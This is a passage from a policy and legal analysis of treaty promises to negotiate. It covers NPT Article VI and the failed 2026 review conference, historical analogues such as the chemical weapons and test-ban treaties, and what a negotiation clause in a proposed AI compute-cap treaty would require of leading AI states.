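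China's stockpile grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, according to Kristensen and Korda. NTI (2026), an American non-profit group, reports that the US Defense Department thinks the stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020 and will reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. On the day New START expired, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said China would stay out of disarmament negotiations for now because its forces were so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

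Britain and France are also moving towards larger arsenals. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced France's first increase since 1992 but declined to give a figure. CSIS attributes the French decision to Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine, better missile defences, and the wish to reassure European allies as American priorities shift.

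Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin made a small diplomatic opening on 19 November 2026, when they met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump had told Fox News that morning that China would stop its build-up only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do. But Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

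The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no basis yet for formal disarmament talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). Daryl Kimball was also sceptical, noting in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 with no tangible results on disarmament. Talks about avoiding accidents and misunderstandings are useful, but governments can continue them for years without discussing the size of any arsenal.

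### Promises at the review conferences

In May 1995 the states without nuclear weapons gave up their threat to let the NPT lapse and agreed to extend it indefinitely. In return they got a set of principles on disarmament, including the test ban deadline, a promise of "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, and more thorough reviews. A separate resolution supported a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, which mattered most to Arab states because Israel had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. The parties could not legally reverse the extension if the nuclear powers neglected the rest of the package.

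| Review conference | Agreed outcome | Main follow-up or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Indefinite extension and principles for disarmament | Test ban treaty concluded but not in force; no treaty on fissile material |
| 2000 | Thirteen practical steps | The United States abandoned several of them |
| 2005 | None | Disputes over the agenda, earlier promises, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Action plan with 64 points | Little further disarmament; a planned Middle East conference in 2012 did not take place |
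| 2015 | None | The United States rejected a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | None | Russia rejected references to the nuclear plant it occupied in Ukraine |
| 2026 | None | The United States and Iran disagreed over Iran's nuclear programme |

The nuclear-weapon states made their strongest promise in 2000, when they gave "an unequivocal undertaking" to accomplish the total elimination of their arsenals. This was much firmer than their duty under Article VI to pursue negotiations. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of seven governments that included Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, had pressed for these words. The undertaking was one of thirteen steps, which also included bringing the test ban into force, negotiating a treaty on fissile material within five years, and preserving the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

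In 2002 the United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty. President George W. Bush's administration also opposed ratifying the test ban, which the Senate had rejected in 1999. At the 2005 conference, Egypt insisted on treating the promises of 2000 as the starting point, the United States resisted, and delegates spent much of the month arguing over the agenda. The thirteen steps were political commitments that a new government could disown without formally breaking the treaty, and the other parties had no procedure for enforcing them.

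The 2010 conference went better, partly because President Barack Obama had endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons the year before. Twenty-two of the 64 points in its plan concerned disarmament, but most of those had no deadline. Obama and his Russian counterpart had signed New START, the main achievement of those years, a month before the conference, so it did not result from the plan. The United States and Russia have not since concluded another treaty to reduce their arsenals.

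This history explains the resentment better than the warhead totals do. A country such as Mexico must let international inspectors check its peaceful nuclear activities, and has done so for decades. Its obligation is specific enough that an inspector can find a breach. When it asks what the nuclear-weapon states owe in return, they can offer a new plan, accept parts of an old one, or explain why circumstances have changed. By 2026, diplomats were arguing over language that states had first agreed in the 1990s.

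Final documents are nevertheless a poor measure of disarmament. In 1985, when arsenals were near their Cold War height, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach a consensus, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 failed to reach one, although arsenals were far smaller. Goodman writes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and he argues that the reviews should not focus on such disputes. Because the conferences work by consensus, one government can block a text for reasons unrelated to Article VI.

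### Who blocked the 2026 conference

The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed outcome. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, told reporters that no state had blocked consensus. He had realised there was none, he said, and so had not put his draft forward. But he also said that a paragraph stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" was "a very important reason" for the impasse (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

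Diplomats who spoke anonymously to Flatoff and Kimball said that the United States had insisted on criticising Iran in the document. Iran refused, and objected that the conference president, Viet, had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. Elbahtimy (2026), who watched the final day, explains in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that if Viet had asked the conference to adopt the text instead of withholding it, either the United States or Iran, depending on the wording, would have had to object publicly.

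Governments openly blamed one another. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American representative said that his country would have joined a consensus on the final draft and that Iran had held the treaty's members hostage. Iran's representative replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country, and accused the Western nuclear powers and their allies of a "manifest violation" of their own obligations. Russia's delegate complained that a large group of delegations had come only to settle political scores.

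The United States then tried to save the section on improving future reviews by proposing it as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed it. China's representative argued that the conference could not pick one part out of a package.

Other disputes were also unresolved, and Chatham House thinks something else might have caused a failure if Iran had not. Russia wanted to delete a passage on North Korea's nuclear weapons, but South Korea objected. States also could not agree on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. In the last round, Viet removed the North Korea passage and the safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently to satisfy Russia.

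Disarmament did not cause the final deadlock, largely because the nuclear-weapon states had already got most of what they wanted on it. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together to strip specific commitments from the draft, despite their differences over how to carry out Article VI. According to the United Nations, the parts that disappeared or became weaker included:

- the urgency of nuclear disarmament;
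- criticism of states that were modernising and expanding their arsenals;
- a successor to New START;
- a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first;
- the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

The last of these is central to the 1995 bargain, in which many non-nuclear states accepted a permanent treaty on the understanding that it would not also make the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent.

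The final draft asked for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" instead of calling for negotiations. The non-nuclear states did defeat American efforts to remove support for the test-ban treaty. They had less success with their plan to question the nuclear-weapon states about their disarmament reports. Earlier drafts required interactive sessions in every review cycle. Elbahtimy notes that the last version limited the sessions to the next cycle, dropped the requirement for interactive discussion, and moved them into a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding campaign groups and other outsiders.

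The conference would therefore probably have adopted a document that committed the nuclear powers to very little if the United States and Iran had resolved their dispute. Elbahtimy found many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to its fate. Speaking for the New Agenda Coalition, Ireland complained afterwards that the non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility and had expected more of it from the nuclear-weapon states.

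### A treaty without the nuclear powers

Some governments had stopped waiting long before 2026. The 2010 conference expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear weapons, and Norway, Mexico and Austria took up the subject at three conferences in 2013 and 2014. Doctors, scientists and relief workers described what a nuclear explosion would do to a city, how smoke from a nuclear war could damage harvests far away, and why no relief agency could cope with the casualties. This evidence gave countries without nuclear weapons a reason to claim a direct say, since the effects would cross their borders too.

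At the end of the Vienna conference in December 2014, Austria pledged to work towards filling "the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than a hundred states later supported the pledge. Treaties banned biological and chemical weapons, but none banned nuclear weapons. The governments behind the campaign moved the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start talks and no country has a veto. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to begin negotiations.

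No nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the conference adopted on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans its parties from developing, testing, making, possessing, hosting, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can join before disarming if it accepts a deadline and a verified plan for destroying its arsenal.

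The treaty came into force in January 2021. At the end of 2025 it had 74 full parties, well below the number of states that had voted for it. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counts 101 states as supporting the treaty at the time of its first review conference, which seems to include states that have signed but not ratified it. He reports that the conference reached nine decisions by consensus. Agreement is easier without nuclear-armed states, none of which has joined the treaty. No NATO member has joined either.

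Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons present it as one of the "effective measures" that Article VI calls for, and as a way of making nuclear weapons disreputable. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. They argued that it ignored the security conditions that made nuclear deterrence necessary and risked weakening the NPT. The treaty has so far eliminated no warheads, since it binds only states that have none. But it has given the dissatisfied governments a way to act together, and none of them has left the NPT.

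### How the nuclear-weapon states answer

The nuclear-weapon states have long answered their critics by citing past cuts. The American military stockpile has fallen 88 per cent, from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 3,700, and France has roughly halved its arsenal. Non-nuclear states sometimes give these cuts too little credit, but most were made more than twenty years ago, and they are weak evidence of present good faith when usable stockpiles are growing. Kristensen and colleagues add that comparisons with the 1950s are misleading because today's forces are far more capable.

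Another reply is that disarmament depends on security. In January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the five nuclear powers declared that they wanted to create conditions "more conducive to progress on disarmament". France now cites the invasion, among other dangers, to defend enlarging its arsenal. Governments do have to consider what their rivals are doing, but each state's response adds to the dangers that others cite. China has expanded its arsenal because of what it sees as a growing threat from other powers, and American officials then point to China when they consider deploying more warheads. An arms race is a poor excuse for not negotiating, because Article VI was supposed to get states to negotiate during one.

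The nuclear-weapon states also disagree about who should move first. At the 2026 conference, the American official Christopher Yeaw said that all five have responsibilities under Article VI, and that the United States had therefore proposed multilateral talks. China's Sun Xiaobo dismissed the proposal as an attempt by the country "with the largest nuclear arsenal" to shift its special responsibility onto others, although on current estimates Russia's arsenal is slightly larger. The wording of Article VI supports Yeaw's position, since it places the duty on every party. Sun's argument is reasonable as it applies to the order of cuts, because the United States and Russia still hold about 86 per cent of the world's warheads, but it is weaker as a reason for refusing to discuss limits on China's own build-up. The first aim of Article VI is to end the arms race, and a state can agree to stop expanding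 its arsenal long before it matches the largest ones.

American officials argue that the shared duties also apply to states without nuclear weapons. In 2018 the State Department began an initiative called Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, which invited nuclear and non-nuclear governments to discuss the tensions that lead states to keep nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear states can help with regional disputes and with verification, as Sweden did in the 1960s through its work on detecting nuclear tests. But many of them suspected that the initiative would replace the commitments of 2000 and 2010 with conditions that nobody could show had been met.

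### Does slow disarmament encourage proliferation?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, told reporters after the 2026 conference that it was wrong for nuclear-weapon states to assume others would keep their non-proliferation promises if nuclear-weapon states neglected their own promises on disarmament. Researchers call this the linkage argument, which holds that progress on disarmament will strengthen support for non-proliferation and a lack of progress will weaken it.

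In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (*International Security*, winter 2012/13), the American political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined whether disarmament by the nuclear powers helps stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Politicians had mostly asserted or denied this link without explaining how it would work. Knopf distinguished the possible causes and considered whether theory and the available evidence supported them. A government might reciprocate if it thought the nuclear powers were keeping their side of the bargain. Disarmament might also strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons, or help officials who favour restraint win arguments at home. But an ally that relies on American nuclear protection might feel less safe as the American arsenal shrank, and consider building its own nuclear weapons.

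Knopf concluded that disarmament probably does help non-proliferation, but only modestly, because it is one influence among several. A government that fears invasion is unlikely to abandon a weapons programme because the United States has dismantled some warheads. The effect is more plausible for a government deciding whether to accept stricter inspections or support sanctions on another state. Knopf clarified the argument more than he tested it. He did not estimate the size of the effect statistically, and nobody can observe how states would have behaved if the nuclear powers had disarmed faster.

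In *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (*Journal of Peace Research*, 2016), Matthew Kroenig tested statistically whether the size of the American arsenal over time was linked to several outcomes. These included whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they helped others to do so, and how they voted on proliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no evidence of a link, which counts against a simple version of the argument, in which fewer American warheads mean fewer countries seeking the bomb.

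This evidence counts less against the version of the argument that diplomats usually put forward. The resentment at review conferences concerns broken promises and unwillingness to negotiate, and the number of warheads is a poor measure of either. The United States had far fewer warheads in 2005 than in 1985, yet it agreed to a final document at the 1985 conference and not at the 2005 one. The size of the American arsenal in any given year is also the same for every country in the data, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed over the period, including the end of the Cold War.

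The history also suggests that any link is weak. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many analysts expected in the 1960s, and the NPT gained most of its members while the superpowers were adding warheads. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), found that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the fact that states with little interest in them are more likely to join. If membership has this effect, resentment would do the most harm by causing members to leave. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, and it did so for other reasons.

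Resentment has had a more visible effect on attempts to tighten the rules. Since 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency has asked states to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Brazil has refused, and said in its 2008 national defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. This matches the form of the linkage argument that Knopf found most plausible. But Brazil also has commercial secrets to protect at its uranium enrichment plant and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, so it might have refused anyway.

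## Have similar promises in other treaties led to agreements?

Some have, but slowly, and mostly after the leading states had changed their minds for other reasons. The best result followed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whose parties promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons and completed a treaty banning them twenty years later. States that promised in 1963 to seek a complete nuclear test ban took 33 years to agree on a treaty, which is still not in force. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1972 to keep negotiating on strategic arms and signed a second agreement seven years later, but the United States never ratified it. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) began their promised talks on farm trade on schedule in 2000 but have never finished them.

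### From biological to chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their manufacture. When governments tried in the late 1960s to ban the weapons themselves, they disagreed over whether to deal with the two kinds together. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of … Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons*, calls the link between the two a stumbling block. Negotiators in Geneva did not agree until 1971 to ban biological weapons first and keep looking for a way to ban chemical ones. That August the superpowers submitted separate but identical drafts, as they had for the NPT four years earlier.

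Biological weapons were easier to ban than chemical weapons. They were slow and hard to control, and the United States had already renounced them in 1969. But both superpowers had large chemical arsenals, and some governments feared that a treaty on biological weapons would remove the pressure to deal with chemical ones. To reassure them, each party promised in Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention to "continue negotiations in good faith" and to aim for "early agreement" on banning the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons, and on destroying them.

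Article IX of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention is firmer than Article VI of the NPT because it makes agreement the aim of the talks and lists what the agreement should cover, much as Castañeda had wanted for nuclear weapons in 1967. The convention's review clause, quoted in Pearson's *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, also required the parties to check progress on "the provisions concerning negotiations on chemical weapons". But Article IX had no deadline, and no court or agency could enforce it.

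Progress was slow for twelve years. American and Soviet negotiators held private talks from 1976 to 1980 and agreed on much of what a treaty would prohibit, but not on how to inspect for violations. The talks lapsed as relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The multilateral committee in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 but did not let it start drafting a full treaty until 1984.

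By then Iraq was using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran. UN investigators confirmed the attacks in March 1984, and the next month Vice-President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva that included short-notice inspections. The Soviet Union resisted such inspections until August 1987, when Gorbachev's government accepted mandatory inspections of suspect sites. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands. The superpowers agreed in 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. In 1991 Bush, now president, dropped an American demand to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making the weapons had joined the treaty.

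Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992. It opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It now has 193 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Its inspectors make routine visits and can investigate alleged violations.

### Did Article IX help?

Article IX cannot explain why the talks were making no progress in 1975 but began to advance in 1987, because its wording was the same in both years. The change in Soviet policy is a much better explanation. Inspection had been the main obstacle, and the Soviet Union removed most of that obstacle in 1987, when the Cold War was not yet over but Gorbachev was already trying to end it.

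The Iran–Iraq war showed that a middling power could make chemical weapons and use them without much punishment. This gave the superpowers a reason to want a worldwide ban instead of a bargain between themselves. But the war explains the urgency of the negotiations better than it explains the agreement, because the fighting stopped in August 1988, four years before the treaty text was ready.

The biological treaty shows that better relations between the superpowers were also not enough by themselves to produce an agreement. That treaty had no inspections. Dando and Whitby (2025) recount in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* that its parties agreed in September 1994 on a mandate to negotiate measures to strengthen it. The parties worked on a verification protocol until 2001. Although the Cold War was over and many of the same governments had just concluded the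 chemical treaty, the talks failed after the United States rejected the draft. Wasil and colleagues attribute the American objection partly to concerns about protecting proprietary information.

Verification was harder for biological weapons than for chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and sales of the chemicals used to make it leave records. But a laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria from a small sample, using equipment that vaccine makers also use. Chemical companies had also helped governments design inspections that the companies could accept, whereas American drug and biotechnology companies were much more worried about revealing trade secrets.

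Article IX probably did more for the biological treaty than for the chemical one, because it helped doubtful governments accept a ban on biological weapons that left chemical weapons for later. It also gave those governments a text to cite at review conferences, and the preamble of the Chemical Weapons Convention refers back to it. Chemical weapons would most likely have stayed on the agenda anyway, since they had been there before 1972 and the General Assembly kept returning to them.

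### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow up to three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted seven. In the treaty's preamble, the three governments sought an end to all tests "for all time" and were "determined to continue negotiations to this end". The NPT's preamble recalls this pledge.

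Testing then moved underground. About 1,500 of the world's roughly 2,050 nuclear tests took place underground, most of them after 1963. The superpowers agreed in 1974 to keep underground weapon tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb, but that treaty did not come into force until 1990. Talks on a complete ban ran from 1977 to 1980 and stopped without a treaty.

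Mexico and five other states tried to use the promise by proposing an amendment to turn the partial ban into a complete one. The parties met in New York in January 1991 to consider it. Amendments needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain opposed this one, so it failed.

Their position changed within a few years. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990, and in 1992 the US Congress forced a reluctant President Bush to halt American tests. Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in 1994, and the NPT conference of 1995 set a deadline for them. When India blocked the text in Geneva in August 1996, Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority the following month.

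Monitoring had also improved. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes an international network of 300 sensor stations that can detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles from a nuclear test. But the treaty comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed it. Baker judges that it is not on track to come into force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

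### Strategic arms after 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. One severely limited missile defences, and the other, the SALT I interim agreement, capped missile launchers for five years. In both agreements, the two countries promised "to continue active negotiations for limitations on strategic offensive arms". Only two governments had to agree, they were already talking, and the five-year term gave them a date to aim for.

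The American delegation also declared that if the two sides did not reach a more complete agreement within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the treaty on missile defences. This was a real threat because the Soviet Union valued that treaty. But when the five years ran out in 1977, the United States stayed in the treaty, and both governments said they would keep to the expired limits while they continued negotiating.

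The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974 but did not sign the treaty until June 1979. Disputes over new weapons, such as American cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber, caused much of the delay. The treaty limited each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling later to 2,250. According to Baker, each side checked the other's compliance with SALT I using satellites and presumably spies, without inspections. That worked well enough for silos and submarines, which are hard to hide.

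Critics in the US Senate doubted that the United States could verify the new limits, particularly after it lost listening posts near the Soviet border because of the Iranian revolution. In January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never voted. Both governments nevertheless said they would observe the main limits, and broadly did so until 1986. The promise of 1972 therefore produced about seven years of informal restraint after the signing of SALT II, though each government also had reason to comply because it wanted the other to do so.

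### Farm trade

Article 20 of the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture is the most exact promise in this group about when talks must begin. The agreement, in force since 1995, made members cut farm tariffs and subsidies over six years. Under Article 20, talks on further cuts "will be initiated one year before the end of the implementation period". Members began them in early 2000, as promised.

Article 20 set a date for starting the talks but none for finishing them. In November 2001 ministers folded the farm talks into the Doha Round, a much wider trade negotiation, and set a deadline of 1 January 2005 for the whole round, which they missed. They came closest in July 2008, when the talks broke down in Geneva, mainly because India and the United States disagreed on how far developing countries could raise tariffs to protect farmers from a surge of imports. In 2015 members agreed to end export subsidies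 on farm goods, but they have not agreed on the general cuts in tariffs and domestic support that Article 20 was about.

The agreement's peace clause shielded many farm subsidies from legal challenge only until the end of 2003. Its expiry should have made governments with large subsidies keener to settle. That pressure was not enough, partly because more than 150 members had to reach consensus, and partly because those governments could keep most of their subsidies without a new deal.

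### Autonomous weapons, November 2026

The newest case concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided that a group of government experts would spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument" on these weapons. States will decide only afterwards whether it should bind them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

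Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed a more ambitious plan in October, under which states would negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks each year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries wanted a draft within one year. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according to JURIST.

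The convention's parties decide by consensus, and Russia used this from the first day to block the agenda. The United States favoured five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, and that the countries in favour gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

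*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night of talks. At about 2 a.m., the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said that he lacked instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer included prohibitions and restrictions.

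The change may matter legally. In 1931 the Permanent Court held that Lithuania and Poland had bound themselves to negotiate by accepting a League resolution, so a conference decision can sometimes create such a duty. It would be hard to argue that this one did, because the parties considered the word and removed it. Russia's objection also suggests that at least one major power thinks a promise to negotiate imposes some burden.

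The decision is still a small advance on the group's previous task. Its 2023 mandate, which the United Nations (2025) quotes, was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The experts are now supposed to write the instrument itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Under an earlier mandate in the same forum, the parties told their experts in 2007 to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, but they gave up in 2011 without a protocol. Norway and other governments had meanwhile negotiated a ban outside the forum, which they concluded in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will now have to do the same.

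### What the successes had in common

| Promise | Subject and timing | What followed | Time taken | Likeliest causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | An end to all nuclear tests; no date | Comprehensive ban of 1996, not in force | 33 years | Superpowers stopped testing; better monitoring; a deadline set in 1995 |
| NPT, Article VI, 1968 | The arms race and disarmament; "early date" for the arms race only | Cuts, mostly negotiated by two states or made alone; no general disarmament | 58 years so far | End of the Cold War for the cuts; rivalry for the lack of more |
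| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IX, 1972 | A ban on chemical weapons; "early agreement" | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 21 years | Soviet acceptance of inspections; the Iran–Iraq war |
| SALT I agreements, 1972 | Strategic offensive arms; a five-year term | SALT II, signed in 1979, never ratified | 7 years | Two parties with a shared interest in limits, then Afghanistan |
| Biological verification mandate, 1994 | Measures to strengthen the 1972 treaty | No protocol | Failed after 7 years | No accepted way to inspect; commercial secrecy |
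| WTO Agreement on Agriculture, Article 20, in force 1995 | Farm tariffs and subsidies; fixed start | Export subsidies ended by a 2015 decision; no general agreement | 20 years for that part | Consensus among many members; little to lose from delay |
| Autonomous weapons mandate, 2026 | An instrument of undecided status; work due in 2028 | Not yet known | – | – |

Negotiators of the chemical treaty, the test ban and SALT II could define their subject. They could list what a chemical weapons ban had to cover, and everyone knew what a nuclear explosion was. Article VI covers everything from the next missile to worldwide disarmament, which makes it easy for states to avoid discussing the main point. A clear subject is not enough, though, since WTO members knew what a tariff was and still failed to reach agreement.

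Agreement was also easier when only a few governments had to consent. The United States and Russia held more than nine tenths of the chemical weapons that states later declared, so a bargain between them settled most of the problem. SALT required only the United States and the Soviet Union to agree. The General Assembly could adopt the test-ban treaty over India's objection, but the treaty could not come into force unless India and 43 other states all ratified it, so any one of them could block it.

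All three agreements had a method of verification that the main parties accepted, at least when they signed. Wasil and colleagues consider verification essential, and point out that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme under the 1972 treaty until defectors exposed it. Baker writes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers tried on-site inspections on intermediate-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones. An incomplete first treaty can therefore make the next one easier if it gives the parties practice in checking each other, though the partial test ban and the biological weapons treaty gave them very little.

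A change in interests seems to matter most. The promises on chemical weapons and testing went largely unfulfilled until the superpowers decided that they needed the weapons or the tests less. Worsening relations stopped SALT II after negotiators had finished the treaty. But this explanation is partly circular, because it is easy to infer from an agreement that interests had changed, and much harder to measure those interests beforehand.

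Six cases with known outcomes are too few to separate these four influences, which can combine in sixteen ways even if each is simply present or absent. The cases are also not independent, because the end of the Cold War helped bring about both the chemical treaty and the comprehensive test ban. And because these cases are well known, they may leave out many forgotten promises of further talks that led nowhere.

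Some of these promises may also have been a sign of the parties' interest in an agreement more than a cause of it. In 1963, and in both the biological weapons and SALT agreements of 1972, the parties promised to "continue" negotiations, so they were already talking and expected to go on. Other treaties have come quickly without any such promise. Canada called for a ban on anti-personnel mines in October 1996, and governments signed one in December 1997. They moved this fast largely because they did not wait for the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined.

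## What would the clause oblige leading AI states to do?

On an ordinary reading, the promise in Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft would oblige a leading AI state to join talks on ending the AI arms race, respond to others' proposals and be willing to change its position. It would not oblige the state to accept a pause, and it probably would not stop larger training runs during the talks. No such clause is in force. Under one, the dialogue that the United States and China set up in September 2026 would have fulfilled little of this duty, because the two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits but did not agree to negotiate limits on their competition.

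### Applying the checklist

Article IX of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* commits each party to negotiate in good faith on "effective measures" to end an AI arms race and prevent any future one. The table applies the tests from the court cases to that commitment. The last column covers the case where judges read Article IX the way the International Court of Justice read Article VI in 1996, as a duty both to negotiate and to bring the talks to a conclusion.

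| Possible duty | Ordinary reading | "Bring to a conclusion" reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attend talks | Required | Required until there is a result |
| Answer proposals | Required | Required, with an alternative if the state rejects them |
| Send delegates with authority to bargain | Required in practice | Required |
| Consider changing position | Required | Required |
| Accept a timetable | Arguable | Probably required |
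| Disclose capabilities | Arguable | Probably required, as far as a limit depends on it |
| Hold back larger training runs during the talks | Arguable, but probably not required | Arguable, with a better case |
| Accept a particular pause | Not required | Not required |
| Stop AI research | Not required | Not required before an agreement |
| Reach agreement | Not required | Required of the parties together, unclear for any one of them |

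A government that kept sending delegates who could only read out a statement from their capital would fail the test for meaningful talks, because those delegates could not consider changing their position. This is true even though the court rulings do not list authority to bargain as a separate duty. Sending such delegates to a first session would be reasonable, but if they still had no authority to bargain at the fourth, the other side would have good evidence that the government was not negotiating in good faith.

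Article IX concerns measures "relating to the cessation" of an arms race, so a state could not meet it for long by discussing only accidents or safety research, which may make a race less dangerous without ending it. The wording is broad enough to cover partial steps, such as a limit on the size of training runs or on the number of chips a country installs. It does not specify which states must negotiate together, so the United States and China could probably carry out their duty in talks with each other, as long as they did not ignore proposals from the other parties.

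Article IX has no dates, so a state that wanted a timetable would have to rely on the rule against abnormal delay. What counts as abnormal probably depends on the subject. A year's delay does little harm when two governments are dividing a seabed, but AI developers can replace their best systems in that time, and the draft requires the parties to review its main limit at least annually. A court might therefore treat six months without a reply as abnormal, though no court has yet applied the rule to anything that changes this fast.

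Article VIII of the draft somewhat strengthens the case for disclosure. Under it, the parties agree to report suspected violations and "insights about dangerous capabilities", and to set up a hotline between their leaders. Article IX adds nothing explicit to this, but good faith might still require a state to give others enough information to judge its position. For example, if a government rejects a limit as too low, the others can fairly ask how much computing its developers have already used. It would probably not have to explain how it trained its systems.

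A standstill would reassure other states more than a timetable or disclosure would, but it has the weakest legal basis of the three. The *Lake Lanoux* arbitrators found no general duty to suspend a disputed activity during talks, and Uruguay's duty to hold off building came from a treaty that set fixed periods for negotiation. The lack of a standstill duty would do limited harm under the 2023 draft, because Article II already bans systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. But leading states are much more likely to accept a promise to negotiate than the ban, and if they accepted only the promise, they could train any system they liked during the talks.

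### What the 1996 reading would add

The main change would be that leading AI states had to keep negotiating after a round of talks failed. A state that had rejected every proposal would have to suggest another way of ending the race, and it would struggle to justify refusing to discuss dates. Hotlines and joint testing would count as progress but would not fulfil the duty.

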